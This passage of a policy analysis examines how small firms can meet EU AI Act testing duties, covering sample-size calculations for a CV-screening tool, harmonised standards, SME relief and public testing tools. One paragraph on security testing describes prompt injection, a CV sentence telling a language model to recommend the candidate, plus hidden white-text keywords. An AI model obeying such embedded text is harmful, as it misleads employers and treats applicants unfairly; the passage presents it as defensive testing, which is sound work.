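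A large supplier has some reason to cooperate, because publishing one set of documentation would be cheaper than answering thousands of customers separately. The agency would then get the same documentation as a bank. The AI Office may also publish free model contract terms, which would save the agency legal work. But suppliers would not have to use them, and a supplier that offers everyone the same standard contract has little reason to change it for a customer of 15 people.

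There is little evidence of what happens in practice. Schnurr reports that firms building on others' AI are already asking their suppliers for clarity about high-risk duties, but gives no figures on how many get an answer. The paper is a legal analysis and doesn't sample contracts or supplier questionnaires, and Sharma's account concerns the deployers' own records. The small customer's weak position is therefore inferred from the text of the law and the suppliers' incentives, and these sources don't show how often suppliers refuse.

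If its supplier refuses, the agency still has to meet every requirement, and a complaint may come too late to help. The agency could look for another supplier that accepts high-risk use and documents its model for that use. Or it could give up its own tool and buy a finished ranking product, which would make it a deployer again and leave the conformity assessment to the seller.

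## What does adequate testing involve, and do the standards say how to do it?

The AI Act lets the provider choose error measures and thresholds, and does not specify how many CVs, X-rays or loan applications make an adequate test. Statistical methods can partly answer these questions, because the number of cases limits what a firm can validly conclude. The EU has left much of the rest to harmonised standards, most of which are unfinished.

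### A test plan for a CV-screening tool

Suppose a firm of 20 people, slightly larger than the CV firm above, sells a tool that reads applications and recommends which candidates to shortlist. Six of them write software, and one of those six knows some statistics. The table gives a rough estimate of what a sensible test plan would require.

| Step | Staff | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the intended purpose | A manager and a recruiter, a few days | None | None |
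| Choose error measures and thresholds | The statistician and a recruiter, a few days | A few dozen CVs for trying out definitions | None |
| Measure the errors | Two recruiters to judge candidates | About 2,900 applications | An office computer or a paid online model |
| Compare groups of applicants | The same, plus the statistician | Up to 45,000 applications, with each candidate's group | The same |
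| Alter and corrupt the inputs | One developer, a week or two | 500 existing CVs, ten versions of each | 5,000 runs |
| Try to mislead the tool | Someone who did not build it, a week or two | CVs written for the purpose | A few thousand runs |
| Monitor the tool after sale | A developer and a recruiter, part-time | Regular samples from customers | Little, but recurring |

Defining the purpose takes little work, but it determines how much work most other steps require. A tool for warehouse and office jobs that accepts applications in Dutch, German and English has six combinations of job and language to test, while a tool for warehouse jobs that accepts only Dutch applications has one. A firm that is short of data can start with the narrower purpose, though widening it later will usually require a new conformity assessment.

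Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this tool. If 30% of applicants are qualified, a tool that rejects everyone is right 70% of the time. The firm would learn more from the wrongful rejection rate, the share of qualified candidates that the tool leaves off the shortlist. It would also need to know how many unqualified candidates the tool recommends, since a tool that shortlists everyone has a wrongful rejection rate of zero.

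Someone also has to decide which applicants were qualified. If past hiring decisions are the reference, a tool that reproduces a recruiter's bias will score well. Job performance is an incomplete reference, because employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done. A better method is for two recruiters to judge each application separately, without seeing the tool's recommendation, and for a third to settle their disagreements.

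### How many applications the firm needs

Suppose the firm expects a wrongful rejection rate of about 10% and wants to estimate it to within 2 percentage points. The standard formula is:

n = z²p(1−p)/d²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the expected error rate, d is the margin, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At that confidence level, about 95 in 100 such tests would measure an error rate within the margin of the true rate. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864 cases. These cases must all be qualified candidates, so if 30% of applicants are qualified, the firm needs about 2,900 applications. Halving the margin to 1 percentage point would quadruple both numbers.

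Comparing groups takes far more. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified candidates from one group and 15% from another. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula for each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

Detecting a difference between error rates of 0.10 and 0.15 requires about 680 qualified candidates per group. If the second group makes up 5% of applicants and 30% of them are qualified, only 1.5% of all applications come from qualified members of that group, so the firm must collect about 45,000 applications. Fifty customers that each receive 500 applications a year would take almost two years to produce that many, and a new firm needs test results before it has any customers.

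The firm needs fewer applications if it uses every qualified candidate from the larger group instead of only 680. It would then need about 415 qualified candidates from the smaller group, or about 28,000 applications in all, but recruiters would have to judge every application. With equal groups, the firm needs about 45,000 applications, but recruiters have to judge only about 4,500 of them if the firm already knows who belongs to which group.

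These numbers apply to a large gap. To detect a smaller one, such as 12% versus 10%, the firm would need about 3,800 qualified candidates per group and around 256,000 applications.

Rare failures require a different calculation. Suppose the tool occasionally loses the second page of a CV and rejects the candidate because of it. If the firm tests n cases and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The test cases also have to reflect the range of CVs the tool will handle in real use.

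A small firm will often have less data. Suppose it finds only 100 qualified candidates from the smaller group and the tool wrongly rejects 15 of them. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, so the result neither establishes a gap nor rules one out. The Act does not make such a test automatically inadequate. The firm can report the range, restrict the tool's purpose and keep collecting data after the sale. But it should not report "no significant difference" as if it had shown that the groups fare equally well.

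### Tests that need fewer real applicants

Some useful tests reuse CVs the firm already has. In a paired test, the firm changes only the candidate's name, for instance from a typically Dutch to a typically Turkish one, and runs both versions, so it doesn't need to collect anyone's ethnicity. Suppose it does this with 1,000 CVs, and the new name takes 30 candidates off the shortlist and puts 10 on. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about once in 450 tests, so the firm has found a fault.

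However, a paired test detects only the bias that the altered detail triggers. The tool might ignore names but mark down foreign diplomas or employment gaps, which are more common in some groups than others. To detect that bias, the firm needs real applications, or at least altered CVs that vary those details too.

The robustness tests work in much the same way. A developer takes 500 CVs and makes ten versions of each, such as a poor scan, a two-column layout, one with missing accents and one with a synonym for a job title. Every version describes the same candidate, so the recommendation should not change and no recruiter has to judge the CV again. The firm decides beforehand what share of recommendations it will allow to change.

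Testing for attacks takes more imagination. A tester can hide keywords in white text, copy the job advertisement into the CV, or add a sentence that tells a language model to recommend the candidate. The last trick, called prompt injection, works when a model treats text in a document as a command. The rule of three does not apply to attacks. Three thousand failed attempts show little about the next one, because an attacker looks for the input that works and then shares it with others.

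Monitoring covers drift, the gradual loss of performance as applicants, jobs or the underlying model change. The firm can rerun a fixed set of CVs after every update, which also shows whether the supplier of a language model has changed something. It can also ask a recruiter to judge 200 recent qualified candidates every quarter. At an error rate of 10%, this sample has a margin of about 4 points either way, so it would reveal a large drop in performance but not a slow decline. The firm depends on its customers for recent applications, so the sales contract should give it access to those applications.

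### What Article 4a allows

A comparison of men and women, or of younger and older applicants, does not involve what EU data protection law calls special categories of data. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation do belong to these categories, and the law generally forbids their processing. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. In the copy of the amendment from the Future of Life Institute, a provider must meet six conditions:

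- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively;
- technical limits prevent re-use, and security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
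- its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

Because of the first condition, the firm should try the paired test before asking anyone about ethnicity. If the test leaves a real question open, its records will help show why.

Article 4a permits the firm to process sensitive data but does not help it obtain them. Few applicants state their ethnicity or religion on a CV, and the applications belong to the customers. A customer that held such data under Article 4a could not pass them to the firm, because the same ban on sharing applies to deployers. The firm could instead send its test program to the customer, which would run it and return only the totals for each group. It could also recruit volunteers and ask for their explicit consent, which data protection law treats as a separate ground for processing.

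The duty to delete sensitive data once a bias has been corrected can make retesting harder. A software firm normally keeps its test set and runs it again after each update. Without the deleted data, it may have to collect new data to find out whether a later version brought the bias back. A large firm with a steady supply of applicants can do this more easily than a firm of 20 people.

### Data, computing and AI testers

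Data constrain the testing of this tool much more than computing does. If two recruiters each spend five minutes on each of the 4,500 applications in the group comparison, the work takes 750 hours. At an assumed €40 an hour, that costs €30,000, excluding the cost of the applications themselves.

The computing might cost less than one day of that work. Suppliers of language models charge by the token, which is a short piece of a word. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the firm might run all 4,500 applications ten times. If each application takes 2,000 tokens per run, the total is 90 million tokens, which costs €180 at an assumed price of €2 per million. A model that reasons at length before it answers might cost twenty times as much, or €3,600, which is still far less than the recruiters' pay.

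An AI agent that spends an hour on each task and uses several other programs costs far more per test case than a tool that reads two pages. But for most tools that sort, score or rank people, a firm that can afford to run the product should also be able to afford the computing for its tests.

AI can do much of the staff's work. A coding agent can write the test programs, produce the altered CVs, invent and try attacks, rerun everything after an update and draft a summary of the results for the technical documentation. This helps a small firm most with the robustness and security tests, where the right answer is known or easy to check. The developer still has to confirm that the program measures what the firm intended, because a mistake in the test code can make the system look better or worse than it is.

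Letting AI decide who was qualified is riskier. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the tool wrongly rejects 30 of them, or 10%. An AI judge recognises all 300 but also marks 35 of the 700 unqualified applicants as qualified. If the tool correctly rejects those 35, the test will show 65 wrongful rejections among the 335 applicants marked as qualified, or 19%. Mislabelling only 5% of the unqualified applicants has nearly doubled the measured rate of wrongful rejection. Careless recruiters would cause the same distortion, so the firm should compare any judge's decisions, human or AI, with a sample that experienced recruiters have checked carefully.

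If the judge and the tool use the same underlying model, the judge may also miss the tool's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Applicants invented by a model reflect what it has learned about CVs and may lack the oddities of real ones. Sending sensitive data to an AI supplier's servers would probably break the Article 4a ban on access by other parties, so the firm would have to run the model on its own machines. AI therefore reduces the need for programmers much more than the need for real applicants and good judgement about them.

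### The standards so far

Harmonised standards could save the firm much of this work by specifying which measures and methods to use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which the Commission has requested standards, from risk management to cybersecurity. Each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, so the firm can see which requirements it covers.

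By the autumn of 2026 the EU had cited one standard. The European Parliament's researchers reported in October that the rest were still in development. The table is based on the list of drafts in Nannini and colleagues and on later official notices. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | AI Act article | Standard | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in October |
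| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft released for comment |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft released for comment |
| Transparency, human oversight | 13 and 14 | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy, robustness | 15 | Formerly planned as prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |

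The part numbers in the 18229 series have changed during drafting. In January 2026, part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, but a later list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, gives transparency as the subject of part 2. A firm buying a draft should therefore check its title as well as its number.

EN 18286, the finished standard, gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical technology, adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, when Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the publication five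 days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The CV firm can use EN 18286 to set out who plans a test, who approves the result and what happens after a failure. But a firm with excellent procedures for choosing a threshold could still choose a bad one, and following the standard creates no presumption that the tool is accurate.

Some firms may already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard that also covers AI management systems, but this does not give them a presumption of conformity. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's.

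### Why biometric firms still need a notified body

Suppose a start-up sells face recognition for recording staff attendance and applies EN 18286 in full. It still cannot choose internal control, because that option in Article 43 depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which concern the system itself. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is in the next part of the Act, with the provider's duties.

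The European Commission's formal request for the standards also limits the presumption to the requirements that each cited standard covers. EN 18286 is still somewhat useful to the start-up, because the notified body will assess the start-up's quality management system and must presume that a system following the standard meets Article 17.

### Methods or pass marks?

No public document suggests that the coming standards will set the same required accuracy for all high-risk systems. A single figure would make little sense, since the standards have to cover CV-screening tools, exam-scoring systems and surgical robots.

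The drafts appear to concentrate on methods. Nannini and colleagues list supporting standards for evaluating computer vision and language processing, and for measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems. The last of these, ISO/IEC 4213, could help the CV firm choose its error measures. But most of the main drafts were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so they described only the subjects of those drafts. The final texts may contain thresholds for particular cases.

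The Commission's criteria for accepting standards also suggest that standards should specify test methods. Its reply to the Ombudsman describes a checklist under which a standard should "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Under the same checklist, requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. If the Commission applies this last criterion strictly, the standards on accuracy and robustness should not require a provider to have its own laboratory or a minimum number of test staff.

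Reproducible methods would help a small firm considerably. It could follow a set procedure or hand it to an outside tester, and a second tester should get the same result. But the firm would still have to find the applicants and defend its view that a wrongful rejection rate of 10% is acceptable for warehouse jobs. The criteria are also in tension, because a clearer and stricter method leaves a small firm less room to scale it down for a simple product.

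There may be a second route for cybersecurity. Under the amended Article 42, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of that law. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first supporting standard on 18 November 2026. A CV tool that customers install on their own computers could use this route, but one that runs only as a website may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

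### Will the standards be ready in time?

The standards bodies have been late from the start. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, attributed the slow progress partly to difficulty in agreeing on what each new standard should cover. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional fast track. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the public comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the drafters address the comments in the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that the fast track applied to six of the most delayed drafts, which were planned for completion in the last quarter of 2026.

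That target now looks hard to meet for risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists May as the month the draft went out, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue page from the German standards institute, lists 11 November as the end of the German comment period. The quality management draft finished its comment stage in January 2026, and the EU cited the standard nine months later. At the same pace, the EU would cite the risk management standard in August 2027, less than four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. One earlier case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the fast track could shorten the wait. But drafts that the committee had not released for comment by the autumn will probably take longer.

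A small firm cannot safely wait until then to start testing. Collecting and judging thousands of applications takes months, and a firm that begins in the autumn of 2027 will miss the deadline. It can start now with the calculations above, which do not depend on any standard, and adjust the rest later. The fast track may make these adjustments more frequent, since a second version of a standard could follow soon after the first.

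The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications as a substitute for the standards at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It mentioned guidance as a way to fill the gap. Guidance can help a firm decide what to test, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### What the standards cost and who writes them

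The price of the standards is a minor obstacle. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft quality management standard from €149.80, and DIN sells the draft risk management standard from €173.40. At similar prices, the nine main standards would cost a firm roughly €1,300 to €1,600, which is less than a developer's pay for one week. Reading and applying them will take much longer than a week.

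A firm may not have to pay for harmonised standards that the EU has cited. In the *Public.Resource.Org* case of March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest justifies their disclosure. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once the EU has cited them, so a small firm can now ask it for access to EN 18286. The ruling does not cover drafts, which have no legal effect, so a firm that wants to prepare early has to pay for them.

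Small firms have some influence on the drafting, but it is hard to tell how much. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. Small Business Standards, an association that represents SMEs, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU has given it an average of €1.65 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. This is more than the consumer, environmental or trade union organisations receive.

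A working group may include few small firms even if one of them chairs it. A company of 20 cannot easily spare its one statistician for years of committee meetings, and the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standards system found that the length of the process and the cost of taking part hinder the organisations that represent small firms and civil society. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the public comment stage is open to all stakeholders in a member country, so a firm can also comment without joining any group. Under the fast track, though, a comment on a successful draft may change only the next version.

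Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission disputes this, citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Neither account shows how well small firms are represented, because the Commission's summary does not separate industry experts by company size. The Commission also has no official statistics on whom the members represent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

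The group took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her office announced the request on 27 November in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

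The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act on such suggestions, and greater openness would not by itself give small firms more seats on the committee. But if the minutes and the experts' employers were public, a 20-person firm without a seat could see earlier which test methods the drafters favour, and whether those methods suit companies with far more data than it has.

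## What allowance do the rules make for small firms?

The AI Act gives small firms a simplified documentation form, a simpler quality management system, reduced assessment fees and lower maximum fines. These measures don't change how accurate or robust a system must be, or what the firm must do to show it. The 2026 amendment widened some of this relief but kept the requirements the same for firms of every size.

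### A shorter file

Annex IV lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Under the amended Article 11, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, SMEs and small mid-caps may provide this information "in a simplified manner". The Commission must create a form for this purpose, and firms that choose the simplified option must use it, so the firm of twelve that sells CV-ranking software cannot write its own shorter document instead.

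The form should save the firm some writing. It will not save much testing, because Annex IV includes the measures of accuracy and robustness, a description of the test data, and signed and dated test reports. A good form can keep these entries short, but the firm still needs the test results.

Notified bodies must accept the simplified form. This helps a small maker of X-ray software, because the notified body cannot reject its file merely for using that form, though it can still object to weak test results. The rule does not help the CV firm, which uses internal control and has no notified body.

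The original 2024 Act already provided for such a form for SMEs, and the amendment extended it to small mid-caps. The Commission does not appear to have published the form by the start of December 2026, and the law sets no deadline for it. But the Commission must adopt guidance and a template for one part of the file, the plan for monitoring the system after sale, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

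Another template gives some idea of how long the documentation form may take. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for deployers that must assess effects on fundamental rights. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is also looking for deployers to test the draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. If the documentation form goes through similar steps, the CV firm may not get the final version until shortly before it needs it. Until then, the firm can work from Annex IV and move the material into the form later.

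### Simpler quality management

Article 17(2), one of two provisions on the quality management system, requires providers to implement the system's thirteen elements in proportion to the size of their organisation. In a firm of twelve people, one engineer might approve design changes and keep the test records, and the procedure for reporting incidents might fit on a page. The firm still needs a procedure for each element, and the article requires the same "degree of rigour" of every provider.

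The original paragraph already applied to providers of all sizes, and the amendment only names SMEs and small mid-caps as particular cases. A firm with 400 employees has therefore gained less here than ACT (2026) implies by listing this allowance among the flexibilities that were previously limited to SMEs. ACT is a trade association for small technology companies and counts Apple among its sponsors.

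Article 63 goes further by letting a firm comply with "certain elements" of the quality management system in a simplified manner. The original version, also available from the Future of Life Institute, covered only microenterprises, so the CV firm was too big to qualify. The amended version covers all SMEs, so a firm with twelve or even 240 employees can now qualify.

The one condition is that the firm must have no partner or linked enterprises. Under the EU's definition, a partner is generally a company that owns at least 25% of the firm, or one in which the firm owns that much. If a large recruitment group buys 30% of the CV firm, the firm loses this relief, though it may still count as an SME and use the short form. Venture capital funds and universities can generally hold more than 25% without becoming partners if they do not control the firm, so ordinary start-up funding need not disqualify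 it.

Small mid-caps do not qualify for simplified quality management, because the adopted article mentions only SMEs. The Commission seems to have expected them to qualify, since its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* announced guidelines on simplified quality management for both groups.

Those guidelines are also supposed to specify which elements a firm may simplify. They too have no legal deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have published them, so the CV firm does not yet know which ones it may simplify. The safer course is to follow EN 18286, the finished standard on quality management, and scale it to the firm's size.

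### Lower fees and smaller fines

*Article 62* requires assessment fees to take account of the needs of SMEs, "reducing those fees proportionately to their size, market size and other relevant indicators". It gives no percentage, so two notified bodies could offer the same firm very different reductions and both claim to comply. The amendment did not extend this provision to small mid-caps.

The relief does not help a firm that uses internal control, because that firm pays no assessment fee. For other firms, its value depends on what notified bodies charge. Under a recital published by Mishcon de Reya, the Commission should also regularly assess SMEs' certification and compliance costs and work with member states to lower them. The recital includes translation as an example of a cost that may be significant for small providers. Recitals create no duties, so a firm could not use this one to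 demand a lower bill.

The relief on fines is more precise. The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, while the maximum for an SME is the lower of the two. The amendment extends the SME rule to small mid-caps, except for fines over practices that the Act bans. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists "tailored penalty caps" among the benefits for small mid-caps without mentioning this exception.

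The table applies these rules to the CV firm, with an assumed turnover of €1.5 million, and to a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million.

| Breach | Fixed sum and percentage | Maximum for the CV firm | Maximum for the small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €105,000 | €35 million |
| Provider's duties, including testing | €15 million or 3% | €45,000 | €3 million |
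| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €15,000 | €1 million |

Without the special rule, the CV firm could be fined €15 million, ten times its annual turnover, for inadequate testing. The lower cap prevents a single fine from putting it out of business, and member states must also consider a small firm's economic viability when they set penalties.

The cap also weakens the incentive to test. Having recruiters judge enough applications to compare two groups of candidates could cost about €30,000, as estimated above. A firm that expected only a small chance of a €45,000 fine would save money by skipping that test. For a small firm, the authorities' power to take a system off the market is probably the stronger deterrent, because losing the right to sell its only product would hurt it far more than the fine.

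### What each provision removes

| Provision | What it reduces | SMEs | Small mid-caps | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Work on the technical documentation | Yes | Yes | The form |
| Article 17(2) | Scale of the quality management system | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Article 63 | Work on certain elements of that system | Yes, without partner or linked enterprises | No | The guidelines |
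| Article 62 | Fees for assessment by a notified body | Yes | No | A rate or method of calculation |
| Article 99 | Maximum fines | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices | Nothing |

The European Commission estimated that its proposal to extend SME benefits to small mid-caps would make the Act easier for 8,250 more companies to implement. That estimate predates the final text, which leaves small mid-caps out of two of the five provisions.

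SMEs also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they may be able to test a system under supervision. This is the only form of relief that could add to a firm's testing capacity, though it leaves the requirements unchanged.

### The requirements that stay the same

The second paragraph of Article 63, which the amendment left in place, says that simplified quality management does not exempt a firm from any other requirement. It names Articles 9 to 15, which contain all the requirements for the system itself, and Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The amendment's recitals also say that relief for small mid-caps should preserve the Act's level of protection.

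The requirements vary with the system, so a tool with a narrow purpose needs fewer tests, but this helps a large company selling the same tool just as much. The number of candidates needed to compare two groups is the same whether the provider has 12 employees or 12,000.

One provision in the amendment can limit the requirements themselves, but it applies regardless of firm size. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements for AI in regulated products where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. A small maker of medical software may benefit, but so would its largest competitor. The CV firm will not benefit because its product falls under Annex III.

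Less paperwork could still help with testing indirectly. If only one person in a firm knows statistics, spending less time on documentation would leave that person more time for tests. Nobody can estimate how much time the relief will save until the form and the guidelines exist. Even with the extra time, the firm would still need to obtain thousands of applications.

### The dispute over exemption by size

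The small-business associations say this relief misses the main problem. ACT welcomes the simplified documentation but argues that "a substantive burden, regardless of timing, remains", because a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper. It had also asked for practical tools and templates, and complains that it mostly got changes to the legal text. The missing form and guidelines support this complaint.

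Toffaletti (2025), secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital companies, proposed in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that the high-risk duties should start for SMEs no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. Toffaletti pointed out that only 15 of 45 planned standards were out in October 2025, and that only eight member states had clearly designated their market surveillance authorities. Toffaletti argued that large providers with compliance departments could cope with the resulting uncertainty, while small firms would have to guess at the rules and perhaps redo the work. The article gives good evidence of the delays but none that they affect small firms differently from large ones.

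The legislature postponed the duties for everyone, to fixed dates. Toffaletti's condition could have meant a longer wait for SMEs. If the EU cites the risk management standard in August 2027, as the pace of the first standard would suggest, they would have had until at least February 2028. Large firms would presumably have started complying earlier, so for a time an applicant's protection would have depended on the size of the company that made the software.

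The main objection to any exemption by size is that a small firm's tool can harm many people, and the harm to each of them is the same however many people the firm employs. If the 20-person firm described earlier had fifty customers, its tool would judge 25,000 applications a year. If 30% of the applicants are qualified and the tool wrongly rejects 10% of those, 750 qualified people a year miss the shortlist. If poor testing lets that error rate rise to 15%, the number is 1,125.

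Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the Act on broader grounds, arguing that good regulation supports innovation by creating trust and legal certainty. They see sandboxes, training and simplified procedures as the right way to help small firms with the cost. Their best example is aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years as safety rules became stricter. Better engines and instruments also contributed, and the example gives little evidence of whether small manufacturers could afford the rules. Two of the four authors work for the online classifieds group Adevinta or one of its sites, so this defence does not come only from academics.

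The associations reasonably reply that a small firm usually has fewer customers and so does less total harm, while many of its testing costs are the same as a large firm's. This is a better argument for a threshold based on the number of people affected than for one based on staff. A firm of eight can sell software that screens a million applicants, and a manufacturer with 600 employees may use a high-risk system on thirty people a year. The argument also supports a public subsidy for testing, which would lower the small firm's costs without reducing the applicant's protection.

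### Other designs in Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, included an actual exemption, but only for some users of AI. The law divided firms into developers and deployers, much as the EU does. Developers of any size had to document how they had evaluated high-risk systems for performance and discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and carry out regular impact assessments.

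A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip those two duties if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed on the developer's impact assessment to consumers. It still had to tell people that it was using the system and explain decisions that went against them. The allowance covered only deployers, so a hotel with 40 employees that bought a finished CV-ranking tool could have qualified, but the twelve-person firm that made the tool could not.

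This exemption is easier to defend than a general one for small firms, because the developer still has to evaluate the system. The exemption ends when the deployer starts training the system on its own data, which is also when the developer's tests become less informative. The EU reaches a similar result for the hotel without a size limit, because its rules don't require deployers to test the system.

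Colorado's exemption has no track record from its first two years, because the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for revisions. The 2024 text is therefore useful as an example of how to design an exemption, but firms doing business in Colorado should check the current statute before relying on it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, relies more on state support and light penalties. Firms that offer "high-impact" AI, a class similar to the EU's high-risk systems, must manage risks, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. The Act has no general exemption from these duties for small firms, but it requires much less proof than the EU does. A firm should try to have its system verified or certified before release, but it does not have to succeed, and the government may help smaller firms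 with the process.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. A small Korean firm without testing capacity can therefore enter the market with weaker evidence than the CV firm would need in the EU. Because of the grace period, we can also learn little from the law's first year about whether small firms would comply under the threat of a fine.

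## What can a small firm get from public institutes, test facilities and sandboxes?

A small firm without testing capacity can get free test software, subsidised use of some laboratories and answers to legal questions. It can also get a period of supervised testing if an authority accepts its application. The software is the easiest to obtain and replaces some of the programming that a test plan requires, but the firm still has to find the test cases and decide which results are good enough.

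### Free software that tests a system

Public institutes and universities have published several free programs and test schemes for AI. They differ in what they test and how much skill they require.

| Tool | What the firm supplies | What the tool does | What comes out | Skill needed | Closest AI Act requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | Test cases, correct answers and access to the system | Puts every case to the system and scores the answers | Scores and a log of each answer | Python programming | Accuracy |
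| AI Verify (Singapore) | A trained model, labelled test data and answers on the firm's procedures | Tests fairness, robustness and the influence of each factor | A report on tests and procedures | Data science | Data, accuracy, robustness |
| Project Moonshot (Singapore) | A connection to a language model or an application built on one | Runs sets of test questions and attack prompts | Scores and a record of the attacks | Some programming to connect the system | Robustness, cybersecurity |
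| Dioptra (US standards institute NIST) | A model, data and a planned experiment | Attacks the model and tries out defences | Performance with and without each attack | Machine-learning security | Robustness, cybersecurity |
| COMPL-AI (ETH Zurich and partners) | Access to a language model | Runs benchmarks grouped by AI Act principle | A score for each principle | Python programming | Several, but for the model only |
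| MISSION KI (Germany) | A description of the system, with evidence | Guides an assessment against a voluntary quality standard | Ratings for each criterion | Knowledge of the system and some testing skill | None directly, as it targets systems below the high-risk class |

Suppose the 20-person firm described earlier has collected its 4,500 applications and recruiters have judged them. A developer loads the applications and the recruiters' verdicts into Inspect, then writes a short program that passes each application to the shortlisting tool. The developer also writes a scoring rule that counts a qualified candidate left off the shortlist as an error. Inspect runs all the cases and logs every answer. The firm can repeat the run after each update and keep the logs with its technical documentation. Using Inspect saves a good deal of programming, but the firm still needs the recruiters' 750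 hours of work.

Inspect also comes with many ready-made tests. Most measure general abilities of language models, such as coding or mathematics, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a product ranks warehouse workers fairly.

AI Verify suits a firm whose model uses tabular data, such as a small maker of credit-scoring software. The firm supplies past loan applications with known outcomes and a column for a characteristic such as sex. The toolkit can then compare error rates for men and women. The firm also answers questions about its procedures. The report follows principles Singapore chose, so the firm would have to transfer the results into the EU's documentation itself. Singapore has also run a pilot that paired firms with paid testers, which is discussed later with commercial services.

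Dioptra comes closest to testing for the attacks that Article 15 lists. A maker of X-ray software could use it to alter images slightly, measure how many more fractures the model misses, and repeat the experiment with a defence in place. But someone has to choose realistic attacks and interpret the results, and a firm that employs someone who can do this already has much of the testing capacity it needs.

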